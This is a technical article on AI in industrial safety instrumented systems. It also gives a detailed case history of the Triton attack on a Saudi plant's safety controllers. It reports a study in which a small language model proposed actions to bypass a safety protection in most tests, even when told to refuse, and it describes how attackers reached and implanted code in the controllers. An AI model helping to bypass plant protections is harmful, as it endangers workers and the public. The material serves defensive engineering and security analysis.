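Fixed logic stays the same until someone changes it, and IEC 61511 requires a formal review before any change. The pressure the vessel can withstand changes slowly, mainly through corrosion, which inspectors measure. A trip point that was right last year is therefore probably still right.

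A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because conditions in the plant come to differ from those in its training data. A new feedstock, a fouled heat exchanger or a replacement sensor may be enough to cause this drift. The usual remedy is retraining, but that can change any of the model's outputs, so testing has to start again. A model that keeps learning while in service is even harder to assess. In its example classification, TR 5469 allows such learning only where the AI has no effect on the safety function.

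The objection is to learned models that engineers cannot review, which include most neural networks. If training produces a linear formula with three coefficients, engineers can write it into the specification and test it like any other logic. They can also study a complicated model, work out a rule from it and program that rule conventionally.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61511 refers anyone who writes safety software in a general-purpose programming language to IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard. The 2010 edition covers AI in one row of a table of design techniques. According to the chipmaker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" at every higher level. A developer may still use it at those higher levels but has to justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor.

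The row is also narrower than this summary suggests. According to TR 5469, the row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Fault correction is one of several methods for dealing with software faults, so the row doesn't obviously apply to a neural network that decides when to close a valve. Analog Devices also quotes a fairly positive passage from part 7 of the standard about AI supporting supervisory actions in diverse channels.

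The 2010 text therefore does not clearly prohibit a supplier from putting a neural network in a logic solver. The obstacle would be the rest of the software requirements. An annex to TR 5469 reviews each of them and finds many workable for AI. It says the measures on programming languages and coding standards can be applied to the libraries that run a model, but are "very difficult" for the model itself.

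The third edition changes the position. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, and the new edition adopts them:

- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can close the gap.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods are sufficient.

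BSI, the British standards body, published the draft of part 1 for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software if the developer meets the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The sentence that sets this out does not mention class III. The draft scope of the software part, also on BSI's site, lists class III, but the wording is too garbled to show whether the committee meant to include it. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record.

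Anton Alexeev of the consultancy Gofore says in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that the new edition of the standard makes "some provision" for non-deterministic algorithms, without going into detail. He thinks the subject will be ready at about the time an AI app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also says how much statistical testing would be enough is an open question.

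A note in the BSI draft allows a safety integrity level (SIL) to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could then truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a neural network, and buyers could mistakenly think the rating covers the network as well as the computer.

Other industries are cautious too. A working group amending the European railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, plans to explicitly acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical.

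### AI inside a safety function, and a safety function around AI

TR 5469 covers two arrangements that are easily confused. In one, AI is part of the safety function and helps decide whether to trip. In the other, AI runs the equipment and a conventional safety function guards it. The report ranks uses of AI by how directly they can affect safety. The levels are listed below, each with an example from a process plant.

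| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A model that decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that checks safety transmitters for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Only in the development of the safety system | A tool that helps engineers design the safety program |
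| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A well-isolated model that forecasts the plant's electricity bill |

At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for class III technology, and class II technology needs additional requirements. At level D, the existing concepts of functional safety are enough.

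A learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi would belong to level C even with a completely separate SIS, because it affects the demand rate. The company would still have to examine the controller. If the controller doubled the vessel's demand rate to 0.2 a year, the expected rate of ruptures would also double, to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, with no change to the SIS.

TR 5469 describes two kinds of conventional guard for AI-controlled equipment. One is a back-up that takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition. The back-up can be another controller or a power cut. The other is a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's outputs within limits. At Yokkaichi, for example, fixed rules limited the learned controller's outputs.

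Output limits are rarely enough alone, because the plant doesn't respond instantly. Keeping the vessel's control valve between 20 and 80 percent open would not keep the pressure safe if someone closed the outlet. A monitor therefore has to act while the plant can still reach a safe state, just as the vessel's trip point leaves time for the shutdown valve to close. TR 5469 adds that very tight limits defeat the purpose of using AI, because the AI then behaves like the limiter. Companies thus have a commercial reason to set wide limits, which leaves more of the protection to the SIS.

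The monitor may itself use AI, but then the developer has to show that it is sufficiently independent of the system it checks. Two models trained on the same simulator might both fail in situations that the simulator gets wrong. Comparing a pressure reading with a limit avoids this source of shared error because the comparison involves no training data.

### The next specification, EU law and the joint guidance

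A technical report is only informative, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing it together. Part 1 contains the requirements and part 2 the guidance, and both cover conventional safety functions that guard AI systems as well as AI inside safety functions. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the record of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new IEC 61508 relies on this series for class II, so developers cannot use the new route until they have both documents.

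European Union law permits learned safety components but attaches duties to them. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or pressure equipment, that needs third-party assessment under EU product law. It also classes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. The duties of suppliers of high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the dates in the 2024 text may no longer hold.

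In voluntary joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can make things up. They recommend that companies limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Any process that uses AI should also be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, at thresholds the company has set.

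This advice is sensible, but it doesn't require the SIS to stay separate. Reverting to traditional automation can mean that an ordinary control loop takes over from the learned controller, and both may run inside the BPCS. The body of the guidance mentions safety instrumented systems only once, while defining types of AI. A company could follow all of the guidance and still run control and safety on the same controller.

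### Language models and the state of the machine

The warning about language models matters because some machines already take typed commands. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) mention a spray-coating machine whose settings a language model can change, with no safety check between the model and the controller. They tested whether such models can tell a safe command from an unsafe one.

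The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the machine. "Open inlet valve for filling" is fine when a tank is half full but dangerous when it is 96 percent full. The researchers assembled 15 pairs of cases like this, with the same command but opposite correct answers, from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model scored on a pair only if it got both answers right. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and sent none of the commands to a real or simulated machine.

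The two cases in a pair share the same command, so a model that sees only the command cannot reliably get both right, however capable it is. One of the four models allowed everything and got 17 of 50 individual answers right, while another refused everything and got 33 right. The second scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones, and neither model got both cases right in any pair. Adding the written safety rules did not help, because the models still were not given the tank level.

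When the researchers also supplied the machine's state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. The model that got none right refused 94 percent of all commands. All four were small open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026, which might well get all 15. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so its score confirms that the inputs were sufficient but isn't an independent test of safety.

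Even so, the experiment supports using fixed logic for this kind of decision. Once a system has the rules and a trustworthy reading of the tank level, a few lines of ordinary code give the required answer every time. A better language model can at best match that. Taukoor and colleagues recommend checking commands against the rules and the current state, and keeping independent interlocks in the controller.

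In a separate test, the smallest model translated typed requests into proposed controller actions. It proposed an action for 83 of the 87 requests to get around a protection. When the researchers told it to refuse unsafe requests, it still proposed an action for 66. They didn't check whether those actions would have worked. A stronger model would probably refuse more often, but a plant is better protected if the model has no means of bypassing a SIF.

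### Hazards without a simple threshold

The best argument for learned components in safety is that they may recognise hazards that fixed logic cannot. If a flange on the vessel starts to leak, the pressure inside may hardly change. Conventional gas detectors sound an alarm when gas reaches them, but the wind may carry it past. A gas-imaging camera may show the plume clearly, and a trained model may be able to reliably distinguish leaking hydrocarbons from steam, which no fixed limit on pixel brightness can do.

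Against this leak, the vessel's SIF has a PFD of 1, however thoroughly engineers have tested its logic. If a learned detector caught eight leaks in ten and shut off the feed in time, it would cut the remaining risk by a factor of five. Rejecting the detector because nobody can prove that it meets SIL 2 would leave the plant with no protection against such leaks instead of imperfect protection. Some chemical reactions present a similar problem, because temperatures, flows and cooling taken together can show that a reaction is running away well before any one of them crosses a limit.

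Supporters of learned detection can also argue that human operators are held to a looser standard. A LOPA may credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, even though operators get tired and nobody can inspect their reasoning or test it exhaustively. There is arguably better evidence for a model tested on thousands of cases.

Camera-based functions can also be specified. TR 5469 mentions two IEC standards that break the task of detecting people near machinery into measurable parts. For example, a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of the detection technology. A plant could set similar requirements for leak size, distance and weather.

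These are good reasons to install learned detectors, but not to replace the pressure comparison, which already works for the hazard it covers. The eight-in-ten figure would come from staged leaks, and it might be much lower in fog or at night. Crediting the detector with a factor of five would require evidence about the leaks the plant will actually have. The comparison with operators is fair but supports a modest credit at most, and an operator who smells gas doesn't depend on the camera.

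### A detector that can only add a trip

A reasonable compromise is to let a learned detector cause a trip but not block, delay or reset one. The LOPA then gives the detector no credit for reducing risk. On the vessel, the current that holds the shutdown valve open could pass through two contacts in series. The fixed logic opens one and the learned detector opens the other. Opening either contact closes the valve, and neither system can restore the current while the other's contact is open.

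With this wiring, the valve gets no command to close only if both systems fail to send one. The probability that both fail cannot exceed the probability that the fixed logic fails, even if the two tend to fail together. A useless detector therefore leaves the PFD for overpressure at 0.0044, and a good one lowers it. This assumes that the added wiring is sound. A short circuit across both contacts could hold the valve open, so engineers have to treat the extra contact and its wiring as part of the SIS.

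Such a detector fits Level C of TR 5469, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure does not affect whether the risk is acceptable. Because of the second condition, the detector should receive no credit in the LOPA. If it did, the company could save money by testing the fixed function less often or building it to a lower SIL, and the plant would then depend on the learned detector.

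The drawback is false trips. Suppose the detector makes one independent decision a minute and wrongly calls for a trip once in a million decisions. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would shut the plant down by mistake about once every two years. The vessel has a real demand only once in ten years, so there would be about five false trips for every real demand. Restarting a plant carries its own risks, and staff who have stopped trusting the detector will want to switch it off. It should therefore have its own bypass that leaves the fixed function active. A company might also require two detectors to agree, or let the detector only warn the operators until it has a track record.

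The arrangement also needs an action that is safe whenever it happens. Stopping the feed to the vessel usually is, but releasing the contents of a whole unit to the flare or stopping a coolant pump may not be.

The same principle determines which data may pass between learned components and the SIS.

| Data | May it pass? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety readings and trip status, from the SIS to a learned detector | Yes | The link carries data in one direction only |
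| Safety readings, from the SIS to a learned controller | Not as an input to control | An analysis would have to show that the overall risk is acceptable |
| Request for a trip, from a learned detector | Yes | A single on/off signal that can only cause a trip |
| Finding that a safety transmitter is faulty | To a technician | It does not change the vote automatically |
| Bypass, reset, delay, new trip point or new program | No | Authorised staff do this under the plant's procedures |

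The first row is consistent with the joint guidance, in which CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out to AI systems without giving them persistent access to the plant's network.

The fourth row restricts learned models even in finding faulty transmitters, a task that suits them, because a diagnosis that changes the vote can block a trip. This can happen even though the model never sends a command to the valve. Suppose the model wrongly rejects one of three working transmitters and the logic then requires the remaining two to agree. If either of those sticks at a normal reading, the SIF will not trip. Delays can also block a trip. If a furnace's low-flow trip waits while a learned controller turns down the burners, the timer should be fixed and should start when the flow drops, whatever the controller reports.

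The second row guards against a mistake that is easy to make when training a controller. Developers like to give a model every available measurement, and the safety transmitter's reading is often useful. If the controller learns to rely on that reading, control and protection again share a transmitter. A one-way link does not prevent this, because the harm comes from how the controller uses the reading.

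## What happened in the Triton attack?

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, reached its SIS and loaded their own code into the safety controllers. The code could have let them disable the plant's protection without the operators noticing. But it had bugs, and the controllers shut the process down in June and again in August. Nobody recognised the June shutdown as an attack, and investigators found the malware only after the August one.

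The security company FireEye named the malware Triton, after the Triconex safety controllers it targeted. Dragos, another security company, called it Trisis, and US government analysts called it HatMan. The American indictment does not name the plant, but E&E News, which covers the energy industry, identified it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. Petro Rabigh began as a joint venture between Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. It makes fuels and more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year.

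### From the office network to the safety controllers

The attackers were in the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, dated their entry to 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

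That article reports a talk by Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the response. Gutmanis said the plant "on paper had a secure architecture". A buffer zone with its own firewall separated the office and control networks and should have blocked direct access from one to the other. But the firewall was badly configured, and the attackers had also compromised the company's remote-access system.

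Around 29 May, the attackers used an administrator's stolen password to go through the historian, a server that stores the plant's measurements, and log in to an engineering workstation in the distributed control system. A historian is a convenient route for attackers because it often connects to both the office and control networks to give office staff access to production data.

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises what US prosecutors say happened next. The workstation was connected to the Triconex safety controllers. The attackers installed a backdoor on the workstation so they could return, collected log files about the safety system, and studied how the workstation and the controllers communicated. They also learned that some controllers would accept new code only after someone turned a physical key to "program",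 and that on others the key was already in that position.

The plant had separate safety controllers, but a computer in the ordinary control system could reach them. Such links are common, and according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a safety instrumented system often has more of them than its operators know about.

### The June shutdown

The attackers chose a controller that was connected to sulphur recovery and burner management equipment and had its key in the program position. Sulphur recovery treats gas containing poisonous hydrogen sulphide, and burner management keeps unburnt fuel from collecting in a furnace. The attackers installed an early version of Triton, and within minutes the SIS began an emergency shutdown.

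Idaho National Laboratory dates this to 2 June, a Friday, while Gutmanis remembered a Saturday evening. Both days are part of the Saudi weekend, when few engineers are at a plant.

Accounts of the investigation conflict. According to Gutmanis, the plant called in the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, which took logs from the machine, checked its mechanics, studied the data in its own laboratory and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. E&E News also reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant. But Schneider told Dark Reading in January 2019 that it had not been on site. It said that the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that Schneider had tested them, found no fault and sent them back.

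It is hard to tell from outside who visited the plant, but Schneider's account probably explains why the laboratory found nothing. The company said that disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory. This fits CISA's later analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which found that Triton's changes to the controller existed only in working memory and disappeared after a full reset.

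A safety controller had shut down part of a refinery with no dangerous condition in the process, and then it passed its tests. That should have prompted more questions. An intermittent hardware fault could explain it, and most engineers would have suspected one in 2017, when no one had publicly reported malware for safety controllers. But the tests showed only that the hardware worked, not what had been running on it, and apparently nobody checked the workstation or the network. The plant restarted after about a week, which gave the attackers two more months to continue.

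### The August shutdown and the discovery

According to Gutmanis, the attackers ran their programs several times in June and July. They also planted software on the historian to collect more passwords. They then put an updated version of Triton on a second controller whose key was in the program position, and within hours it was on other controllers too.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety controllers tripped again. Gutmanis said six controllers were affected, though early reports mentioned one. The engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, E&E News reports.

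Part of the complex stayed down until about 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems far too low. Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion worth of products a year, or about $1 million an hour, and stopping even a few units for ten days would normally cost much more than an hour of the company's sales.

This time the engineers searched more widely. They found regular, unexplained signals between the office network and the operational workstations, and remote logins to engineering workstations from the office side. The company's antivirus software had already flagged traffic from a well-known password-stealing tool. Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of the company, sent a team that included Gutmanis. At first the team could not rule out an insider. Then it found the Triton files, along with a lot of other malware.

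The attackers noticed the investigation and deleted Triton from the engineering workstations but stayed in the company's network. When the company changed its passwords and began requiring login codes sent by text message, they edited the phone numbers in its contact lists so that the codes went to them. Several weeks later, prosecutors say, they searched a file server for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. FireEye, which the company had hired to take over the response, published the first account of the malware on 14 December 2017 without naming the plant.

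Idaho National Laboratory used the published evidence to count 41 traces that the attackers would have left before the August shutdown. It judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them in the preceding 90 days. These counts were made with hindsight, and at the time each trace would have been one odd event among thousands. Still, the June shutdown could have led someone to the other traces.

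### How many shutdowns were there?

The December 2017 reports described a single incident, and some later summaries still do. The British sanctions entry, for example, mentions only the August incident. The first shutdown became widely known when Gutmanis spoke about it in January 2019.

Official sources have since confirmed both shutdowns. In March 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges that describe two automatic emergency shutdowns, both due to a fault the malware caused. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the use of the malware to June and August 2017. The British Foreign Office also reported two shutdowns, in a statement quoted in TASS's *UK sanctions Russian research institute*. These accounts agree with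 the responder's, so there is little reason to doubt the number.

### What the malware did

Triton could load programs into a Triconex controller without the manufacturer's software. It ran on a computer with access to the safety network and communicated with the controller in the manufacturer's programming protocol. Schneider had never published it, but CISA thinks the attackers could have worked it out from related documents and from traffic between a workstation and a controller. The protocol version used at the plant did not require the sender to prove its identity, so the controller treated the attackers' program like one from the plant's engineers.

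This program served only to deliver more code, which it placed inside the firmware in the controller's working memory. Firmware is the built-in software that runs beneath the safety program and carries out its instructions. Triton then replaced the delivery program with one that did nothing. It also disabled a check that would have stopped the controller if its running firmware no longer matched the stored copy.

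From then on, anyone on the safety network who knew how to address the hidden code could read and change the controller's memory and run further code, while the plant's own safety program kept running. CISA's analysts, working with Schneider, corrected known bugs in the hidden code and confirmed in tests that it could run any code an attacker sent.

On the pressurised vessel, an attacker with this access could have raised the trip point above the vessel's bursting pressure, or kept current flowing to the solenoid valve whatever the transmitters read. Either way, the SIS would have appeared healthy to the control room. The Justice Department says the malware was meant to make the system operate unsafely while it seemed to operate normally. However, the files that investigators recovered contain no changed trip point and no instruction to ignore one.

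According to CISA, the Triton sample worked on one model of main processor, and only with firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. A modified sample might have worked on some earlier or later versions. Dragos argued that adapting the attack to another plant would take a lot of work even if that plant had the same controllers, because every SIS is programmed for its own process.

### Why the attack caused a safe shutdown

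According to the FBI, bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant went to its safe state automatically. The malware contained no command to shut the plant down. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the responders traced the August trip to a failed check between redundant processors whose application code did not match.

According to Dragos, a Triconex controller normally keeps running when one of its three processors disagrees with the other two, and takes that processor out of service. A full shutdown suggests that the mismatch went beyond one processor. CISA's tests of the malware also caused processor faults. Designers of safety controllers plan for such faults, so the output cards can move to a preset safe state if the processors fail altogether.

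So the controllers tripped because the change was botched, not because they detected an intruder. If all three processors had held the same copy of the malicious code, voting would have missed it. The fail-safe design helped by turning an internal error into a trip, but this protection depended on the attackers making an error. They made one in June, and their updated version also failed. Gutmanis's remark that the company "got lucky" seems fair.

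### The key switch

The key on the front of a Triconex controller guards against unauthorised changes. The controller accepts new programs only when the key is in the "program" position. To change the safety program, an engineer has to go to the cabinet, turn the key from "run" to "program", load the change and turn the key back.

At Petro Rabigh, several controllers were in normal operation with the key still in the program position. E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only these. It isn't clear why the plant had left them that way. One likely reason is convenience, since ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first US government analysis, points out that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often. (ICS-CERT was the government's response team for industrial control systems and later became part of CISA.)

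If every key had been in the run position, this attack would probably have failed, or at least stalled until an engineer turned one for legitimate work. An attacker with two months to spare could have waited for that. CISA found that once the hidden code was in place, it worked in any key position, including "run". If an engineer had noticed the mistake in July and turned the key back, the controller would have looked properly locked, but the attackers could still have controlled it. Only a full reset would have removed the code.

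### Did the attackers use a flaw in the product?

Early accounts disagreed about whether the malware exploited a flaw in Schneider's controller. In December 2017 Dragos wrote that it "leverages no inherent vulnerability" in Schneider's products. Five days after the date on that report, ICS-CERT was still trying to find out what some steps of the loading process did to the controller. In early 2018 Schneider presented its own investigation at the S4 security conference in Miami. Its researchers had found that the malware exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller, according to E&E News.

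CISA's February 2019 analysis supports Schneider's account. A weakness in the firmware allowed an ordinary program to gain privileges that only the firmware should have, and Triton used these to install its hidden code. The FBI's 2022 notice also refers to a vulnerability, which Schneider has since fixed.

The later accounts are more reliable. CISA and Schneider could test the malware on the controllers, whereas Dragos had not received two of the four files that Triton loaded into them. Manufacturers also rarely announce a flaw in their own product after a security company has said there was none.

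Dragos was right about the first step, though. The attackers could load a program without exploiting a flaw, because the protocol didn't check who was sending it and the key was in the wrong position. They needed the flaw to get from that program into the firmware, where their code would be hidden and work regardless of the key's position. Fixing the flaw would have blocked this second step, but anyone who could load a program could still have tampered with the safety logic, though more visibly.

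### What did the attackers want?

Investigators have established that the attackers reached the safety controllers, installed code on them that allowed remote control, and caused two shutdowns. That they intended to cause physical damage is an inference.

Dragos assumed that the two files it lacked contained replacement safety logic. ICS-CERT had what appear to be the same files, and they were the loader and the hidden code. The commands that the attackers would have sent to that code are not publicly known, and neither is any tool for upsetting the process. The attackers would have needed such a tool unless they meant to wait for an accident, because, as ICS-CERT noted, a disabled SIS does no harm while the process runs correctly.

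CISA thought it very likely that a second tool existed and wrote that "this piece of the puzzle has not yet been revealed." The one hint its analysts found was code in Triton that supports industrial protocols Triton does not use. That code may have come from a companion tool for the control system or from an unrelated project. Even without a second tool, the attackers had access to an engineering workstation in the control system, which might have been enough to cause an upset.

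The best evidence that the attackers meant to cause destruction is the trouble they took to keep the plant running. Dragos pointed out that tripping a plant takes far less knowledge than disabling its protection unnoticed. The attackers had already caused a shutdown in June, yet they came back with an improved version of their tool. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, the tool also tried to return the controller to normal running if loading failed. This is all consistent with the attackers wanting control of the SIS and causing the shutdowns by accident.

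The British government reached the same conclusion. It refers to evidence that the shutdown was unintended and that the attackers were trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion, in its reasons for imposing sanctions, reprinted in the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022). It does not describe the evidence, which may come from intelligence.

The attackers controlled the SIS, but they may not have planned to use it that summer. People who spoke to E&E News believed the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. Gutmanis thought the plant might have been a testing ground for attacks elsewhere. The recovered code is equally consistent with both explanations and with an imminent attack. In all three, the attackers were preparing to cause damage somewhere, so the explanations differ mainly in when and where.

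How much harm the attack would have done is also uncertain. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulphide, and E&E News also quotes him on possible explosions. Dragos expected the other layers of protection to limit the damage in most cases, and thought the attackers would have needed detailed knowledge of the process to find a hazard with no mechanical protection behind the SIS. That knowledge is hard to get, but these attackers had been reading the plant's historian and engineering files for months.

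### Attribution, charges and sanctions

In October 2018 FireEye said with "high confidence" that activity connected with the attack came from a Russian state institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM). Its evidence included a nickname in one of the attackers' tools, which led to a person at the institute. Someone using an internet address registered to the institute had also shown an unusual interest in reports about Triton. Iran had been an early suspect because it is a rival of Saudi Arabia and investigators had found signs that a group linked to its government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks.

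FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton, and inferred this from the institute's expertise. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without approval, though it found that less plausible. The motive was puzzling because relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017. The theory that the plant was a testing ground would explain the choice of target, but nobody has confirmed it.

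On 23 October 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute, as reported in RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The Treasury's reason, according to Chemistry World, was that the institute had built customised tools for the August 2017 attack.

In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the Justice Department made the indictment public on 24 March 2022. It charges him with conspiracy to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information. Britain added the institute to its sanctions list the same day, and Lursoft, a Latvian data company, still showed the entry in September 2025.

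An indictment is an accusation, and the Justice Department notes that defendants are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise. A private investigation and two governments also linked the attack to the institute, but they may have shared evidence, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings.

### The manufacturer's response and the group's later activity

Schneider told Dark Reading that one of its local engineers responded within four hours when the plant asked for help in August. Gutmanis complained that Schneider never shared its findings with his team. Schneider replied that the plant had told it to report only to FireEye. However, Schneider did publicly describe how attackers had beaten its product, at the S4 conference, which was unusual for a manufacturer.

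In December 2017 Schneider advised its customers to isolate their safety networks, lock the controller cabinets and set an alarm for any key in the program position. It also offered to check controllers for the malware. From February 2019 these checks required a support contract, according to ICS-CERT's *ICS Advisory (ICSA-18-107-02)*, so some older controllers may not have been checked. Version 11.3 of the controller, released in June 2018, fixed the flaw, and a newer model, the Tricon CX, added more security from version 11.4 on.

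Some newer Triconex controllers also require a digital signature on programs. CISA called this a stop-gap at best, because the certificates are on the programming workstation and an attacker who controls it could use them.

The group later pursued other targets. Between February and July 2018, the conspirators researched refineries in the United States and tried but failed to break into their owner's computers, according to the Justice Department. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a Washington research group, mentions reports of scans for weaknesses at 20 or more American electric utilities. In April 2019, FireEye announced that it had found the same group inside a second critical infrastructure facility, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. None of these sources describes further tampering with safety controllers.

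The latest official assessments of the group appear to date from March 2022. In *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy said they had no information that the group had intentionally disrupted American energy infrastructure. In a separate notice issued the same day, the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector worldwide. The FBI added that others could design a similar attack on other makes of SIS, and that older Triconex controllers with the flaw were still in use.

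## What does independence mean when the failure is deliberate?

Two protection layers are independent against an attacker only if taking over one does not help the attacker take over the other. Separate sensors, processors and valves do not ensure this. A stuck control valve has no effect on the shutdown valve, but an attacker who has taken over the BPCS can use passwords, drawings and network connections found on the way to attack the SIS.

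### The attacker as a common cause

The vessel's LOPA assumes that control failures are independent of the SIF's state. An attacker can disable the SIF before upsetting the pressure, so that the SIF is almost certain to fail when it is needed. Such an attacker is a common cause of failure, like the solids that plug both transmitter lines, but acts deliberately, whereas the solids reach the second line by chance.

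SANS, a security training company, described Triton as a "supporting attack", meaning one that makes another attack more harmful. Attackers who had only disabled the vessel's SIF would have to wait an average of ten years for an accidental demand. If they also controlled the BPCS, they could create the demand the same day.

The SIF's PFD of 0.0044 is an average, so it applies to control failures that happen at random times. The probability of failure is twice as high just before the yearly test and is 1 during a bypass. Someone who can read the plant's maintenance records may be able to time a deliberate failure for either period.

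According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, attackers who reprogram both the control system and the safety system can push a plant into an unsafe state without the staff realising it. The LOPA credit for operators responding to an alarm is no longer valid if the alarm depends on a system the attacker controls.

### Why identical copies fall together

Suppose each of three safety processors has a 0.001 chance of being faulty when a demand comes. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are faulty is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million, so a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote is over 300 times less likely to fail than one processor. If an attacker tries to load the same altered program into all three, the probability of failure is the probability that the attacker succeeds.

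*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes this as the main objection to relying on redundancy for security. Making the copies different helps, but less than one might hope. If two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in a million. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than independence would predict, though a pair was still much more reliable than one program.

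Littlewood and Strigini's most useful advice for a plant is to make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. The vessel's relief valve follows this advice well, because an attacker who has compromised the BPCS and the SIS over a network still cannot control its spring. A second programmable controller from another supplier follows it less well. It probably has different software flaws, but if engineers program both controllers from the same network, one stolen password may give an attacker access to both.

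### Which forms of separation held at Petro Rabigh

The plant had most of the separations that a designer would list, and the attackers got past nearly all of them.

| Form of separation | What the plant had | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | Safety controllers separate from the distributed control system | The attackers needed purpose-built malware, but could reach the controllers from the control system |
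| Network path | A firewall and buffer zone between the office and control networks | Failed, because of bad configuration and compromised remote access |
| Engineering workstation | A workstation for programming the safety controllers | Failed, because the attackers could log in remotely |
| Write protection | A physical key on each controller | Held where the key was in the run position, failed on at least six controllers |
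| Voting | Three processors in each controller | Gave no protection against identical malicious code, though a mismatch between processors caused the August trip |

The attackers had to do a lot of development work because of the separate logic solver, but it gained the plant little time. The first shutdown came only four days after the attackers installed their backdoor, according to Idaho National Laboratory's dates.

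The failures in the network and the workstation were also related. Stolen administrator credentials helped the attackers past more than one of the three barriers (the firewall, the password and the workstation), and their remote sessions looked like an engineer's ordinary work. An analyst who gave each barrier a one in ten chance of letting an attacker through would therefore have been wrong to multiply them to get one in 1,000. The controllers could also restrict which computers connected to them, but according to CISA this restriction checked only the network address, and an attacker in control of the programming workstation already had the right one.

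The key switch was the only separation that stopped the attackers anywhere, because it can only be turned by hand at the cabinet, not with a stolen password. Among the signs that staff could have noticed, Idaho National Laboratory lists alarms showing that some controllers were in program mode, which meant they lacked this protection. The laboratory also reports that operators saw safety alarms from the controllers during the attack and dismissed them, because the procedures only required them to acknowledge these alarms once a day.

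The attack ended before it could test any mechanical protection.

### Adding attacks to the LOPA equation

Tantawy and colleagues developed Cyber LOPA to include such attacks in the calculation. They still treat the physical failures of the BPCS and SIS as independent, but they link the two systems' failures under attack. The method needs four probabilities:

- b, that a direct attack takes over the BPCS
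- s, that a direct attack takes over the SIS
- x, that an attacker who has the BPCS gets from there to the SIS
- y, that an attacker who has the SIS gets from there to the BPCS

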